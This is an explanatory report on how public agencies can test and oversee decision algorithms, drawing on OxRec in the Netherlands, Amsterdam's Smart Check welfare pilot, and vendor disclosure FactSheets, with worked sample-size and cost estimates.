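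Different flaws require different overseers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of performance across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. Colleen Taylor understood the fault in Robodebt but could not change the scheme, and the people who could change it did not act on her warnings. An agency can prepare by naming who should notice each kind of flaw and who must repair it.

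Gaube and colleagues provide a template for writing this down. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they found that the system's two overseers might each leave the oversight to the other. They also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but did not measure whether it reduces errors.

### Testing the software before reading the files

The Dutch probation service used OxRec about 43,500 times a year. If a second official had spent ten minutes reviewing each score, the reviews would have taken 7,250 hours a year, or about 4.5 full-time posts at 1,600 hours each. The reviewers might still have missed the faulty formulas, because nothing in a client's file shows what the score should be.

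A few test cases worked out by hand could have exposed OxRec's faults. Someone who did not write the software uses the specification to calculate an invented client's score, then compares it with the software's result. Several cases are needed because faults can cancel each other out. Two of OxRec's faults did so for a client detained for three months who had no drug problem, and the software used the right formula.

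A better set of test cases starts with one ordinary client and changes one answer at a time. OxRec uses thirteen characteristics, so the set needs at least fourteen cases, plus a few on either side of each cutoff, such as detention for just under and just over six months. The tester must compare exact percentages, because many wrong scores still fell into the right risk category. At an hour per case, twenty cases would take twenty hours, and a programmer could set the software to rerun them after every update.

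These tests show whether the software follows its specification, but not whether the specification is any good. The Dutch version of OxRec would have passed them even though it ignores severe mental illness. Testers can't easily calculate a complex machine-learning model's output by hand, but they can still check whether the right data reach it. In Allegheny County, a test family with a known history might have revealed that the database was returning zeros. To test a chatbot, specialists can write the correct answers to a set of questions in advance.

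### Measuring what officials catch

To measure its officials' catch rate, an agency can plant recommendations that it knows to be wrong. The number it needs is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected catch rate and m the acceptable margin of error. Estimating a catch rate near 60 percent to within 10 percentage points takes about 93 planted errors, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 369. Without planting any, an agency whose algorithm is wrong 5 percent of the time would have to establish the right answer in about 1,860 cases to find 93 errors.

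An official who received one planted error a month would take nearly eight years to receive 93. Eight officials would together receive that many within a year, so the method is better for measuring a team than one person. The agency also needs to know the false alarm rate. If the rate is near 10 percent, estimating it to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 recommendations known to be correct.

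Old cases with settled outcomes are the safest place to plant errors, because somebody has to stop an error planted in a live case before it affects the claimant. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may make officials more alert than usual. One extra error among thirty cases a month would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5 to about 8 percent. The results are also weak evidence of whether officials would notice kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

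An agency can measure how much a score influences officials by hiding it in a random sample of cases. Suppose officials agree with the score 78 percent of the time when they see it before deciding, and would agree 70 percent of the time without seeing it. The agency would need about 470 cases with the score and 470 without to detect this difference reliably. Each group is about 1 percent of a year's OxRec scores. The comparison does not measure whether the influence improves decisions.

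A random sample of cases that the algorithm passed can show what it misses. If reviewers check 400 of these cases and find 12 with serious errors, the true share is probably between about 1.5 and 5 percent. If the reviewers also wrongly object to 2 percent of the cases without serious errors, they will add about eight false findings to the twelve real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check those twenty cases without knowing what the first one concluded.

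### Amsterdam measures its own bias

Amsterdam put several of these ideas into practice with Smart Check, a machine-learning model for welfare applications that the city began designing in 2019. Caseworkers normally read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city wanted to use Smart Check for the initial screening, so that fewer applicants would be investigated and a larger share of those investigations would find errors.

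Amsterdam's Smart Check model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged welfare applications that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, which made Smart Check much less opaque than many such systems. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

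Before the model could affect anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also measured which groups its caseworkers wrongly flagged, which agencies rarely do.

Lighthouse Reports later obtained the code and asked the city to run further tests. Its figures for the first model show how much depends on the choice of measure:

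| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

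That choice has a weakness. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. Even if the city had lowered the second measure for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7 percent, the same as for Dutch applicants, the model would have flagged about 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch ones.

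To correct the bias, the data team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. The gap by nationality largely disappeared, and in internal tests the model seemed 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

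### The pilot and the decision to stop

Between June and August 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

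Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the threshold too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people on welfare. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but it's less clear why the bias changed direction.

Chance may have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the shares were 24.4 and 20 percent, the gap would arise by chance only about one time in thirty.

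Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing for about twelve more months. In the first scenario, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications to detect the gap reliably, which would have taken a year at the pilot's pace. But continuing would have exposed more people to needless investigations based on a model that performed no better than caseworkers.

The published accounts disagree about how the pilot worked. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model's results with theirs. The City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register mentions an enforcement employee who checks the result. The accounts may describe different steps, but the discrepancy matters because only a parallel review of all applications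 could show whether caseworkers would have done better.

The bias figures should also be read with some caution. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records with the journalists, so the city ran their tests itself and gave them totals. It could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. It estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

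### What Amsterdam should have learned

People involved in the project still disagree about what to learn from it. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, had called for an end to the experiment. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to the idea itself because he thought past behaviour was not a legitimate basis for judging what people will do. He also warned that correcting one bias could leave others hidden, for example against women with a migration background.

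The size of the pilot supports his warning. Dividing 1,600 applicants by gender, migration background and parenthood produces eight groups of 200 if they are equal in size. With groups this small, a test would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 10 percent in one group and 20 percent in another.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that stopping it was also a choice. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

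Berkers's objection justifies testing the caseworkers as carefully as the model, but it is a weak reason to keep a model that performed no better and sent more people to the investigators. The pilot does not prove that every such model would be unfair. Oversight worked fairly well in the pilot, because the city compared groups before and during live use, and an official with the power to stop the model did so within months.

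Regular monitoring also produces false alarms. An agency that compares eight unrelated pairs of groups every month, using a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate, will get at least one false alarm in about a third of months even if its model is fair. It should therefore investigate a single alarm before changing the model.

### Making staff reports useful

Staff may notice faults that no planned test covers, but their reports can easily get lost. Suppose a fault affects one in 500 of an agency's 43,500 cases a year, or 87 cases. If officials notice 60 percent of them and report one in five of those, the agency receives about ten reports a year. Someone would probably notice the pattern if the reports were in a shared list with a field for the cause, but not if they went to ten different managers.

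The guide by Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban proposes several ways to use such reports. It was published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which helps advocates fight benefit cuts caused by technology. If an algorithm regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too few hours of care, the guide recommends that senior staff correct the algorithm instead of expecting front-line staff to adjust every case. It also recommends that managers investigate if the number of overrides suddenly drops.

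The guide recommends telling front-line staff about known faults, giving them more time as caseloads grow, and not rewarding them for speed. It also proposes paying benefit recipients to take part in oversight and giving them formal powers to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. Little research has tested these proposals in benefits agencies, and the guide leaves open what training staff need.

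### What vendors disclose

Agencies often buy algorithms from companies and depend on those companies for information about them. In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, asks vendors to complete a "FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data and performance. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

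Two researchers scored the answers on a three-point scale published by CDT. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets received the top score on intended use and its limits, and 22 received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, although 18 of these named a way to measure performance.

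Even an accuracy figure may be of little use without details of the test behind it. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If its system got 18 of 20 answers right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent, compared with 88 to 92 percent if it got 900 of 1,000 right. A test on easy questions would also be a poor guide to accuracy on difficult ones.

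The interviews suggest reasons for the gaps. Vendors saw the FactSheet partly as advertising and worried that competitors could obtain their answers through public records laws. Some vendors build their products on another company's language model and don't know what data went into it. Agencies also did not always want technical detail. One finance specialist cared only about how a product would solve the problem.

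Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that FactSheets are useful for starting a conversation but cannot replace audits, pilots or an agency's own tests. The scores measure what vendors disclosed, not how good their products are. These vendors had chosen to work with the coalition, so others may disclose less. The researchers also volunteered with the coalition and ran the study with its leaders, which gave them good access but made them less independent.

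An agency has the most leverage before it signs a contract. It could require the vendor to let the agency run its own test cases, to keep records of every input and output, and to announce changes to the model in advance. The vendor could do all of this without revealing its methods. If such terms had applied in Barcelona, the auditors could at least have seen which searches left out which candidates. But outside tests may show that a product treats groups differently without showing why, and a vendor cannot hand over information it never received about a language model.

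### Being able to stop

The power to suspend an algorithm is of little use if the agency cannot work without the algorithm. The Dutch probation service took seven months to pause OxRec. At the usual rate, OxRec would have produced about 25,000 more scores in that time.

A prepared fallback would have shortened the delay. If assessing a client without the score takes an extra 15 minutes, the service needs about 900 more staff hours a month, or nearly seven full-time posts. An agency can calculate this in advance, decide which work to postpone, and name the person who may order the switch to the fallback.

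Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also recommend that agencies be able to return quickly to decisions made by people alone. If a lack of oversight staff delays benefit decisions, they suggest that agencies consider approving claims by default. That would protect people like Anna, who need money immediately, but it would also mean paying some dishonest claimants. Default approval would make no sense for a score that predicts violence.

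### What the tests would cost

The table estimates a year's work for an invented agency with 43,500 scores. The hours are rough assumptions, and the last column shows the available evidence for each practice.

| Practice | Hours a year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty test cases worked out by hand | 20 | Inspectors found OxRec's faults through a similar comparison |
| 93 planted errors and 384 right recommendations | 130 | Researchers have used the method in experiments |
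| 400 passed cases, with second reviews | 70 | DWP already checks randomly chosen cases |
| Comparing groups, two days a month | 190 | Amsterdam and Barcelona found differences this way |
| Answering staff reports, four hours a week | 200 | Mostly recommended; Dutch police correct some profiles this way |
| Checking vendor contracts and rehearsing a suspension | 80 | Recommended only |

The tests take 690 hours in total, less than half a full-time post and about a tenth of the time needed to review every score a second time. If the algorithm saves officials five minutes per case, or 3,625 hours a year, the agency could run these tests in the time saved, but a second review of every score would take twice as many hours as the algorithm saves.

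Testing is harder for small agencies, because the sample size they need depends mainly on the precision they want. A town with 500 applications a year needs the same 93 planted errors as a national service, and it may not employ a statistician. Towns that use the same product could share test cases and combine their results, although a fault in one town's data might then go unnoticed.
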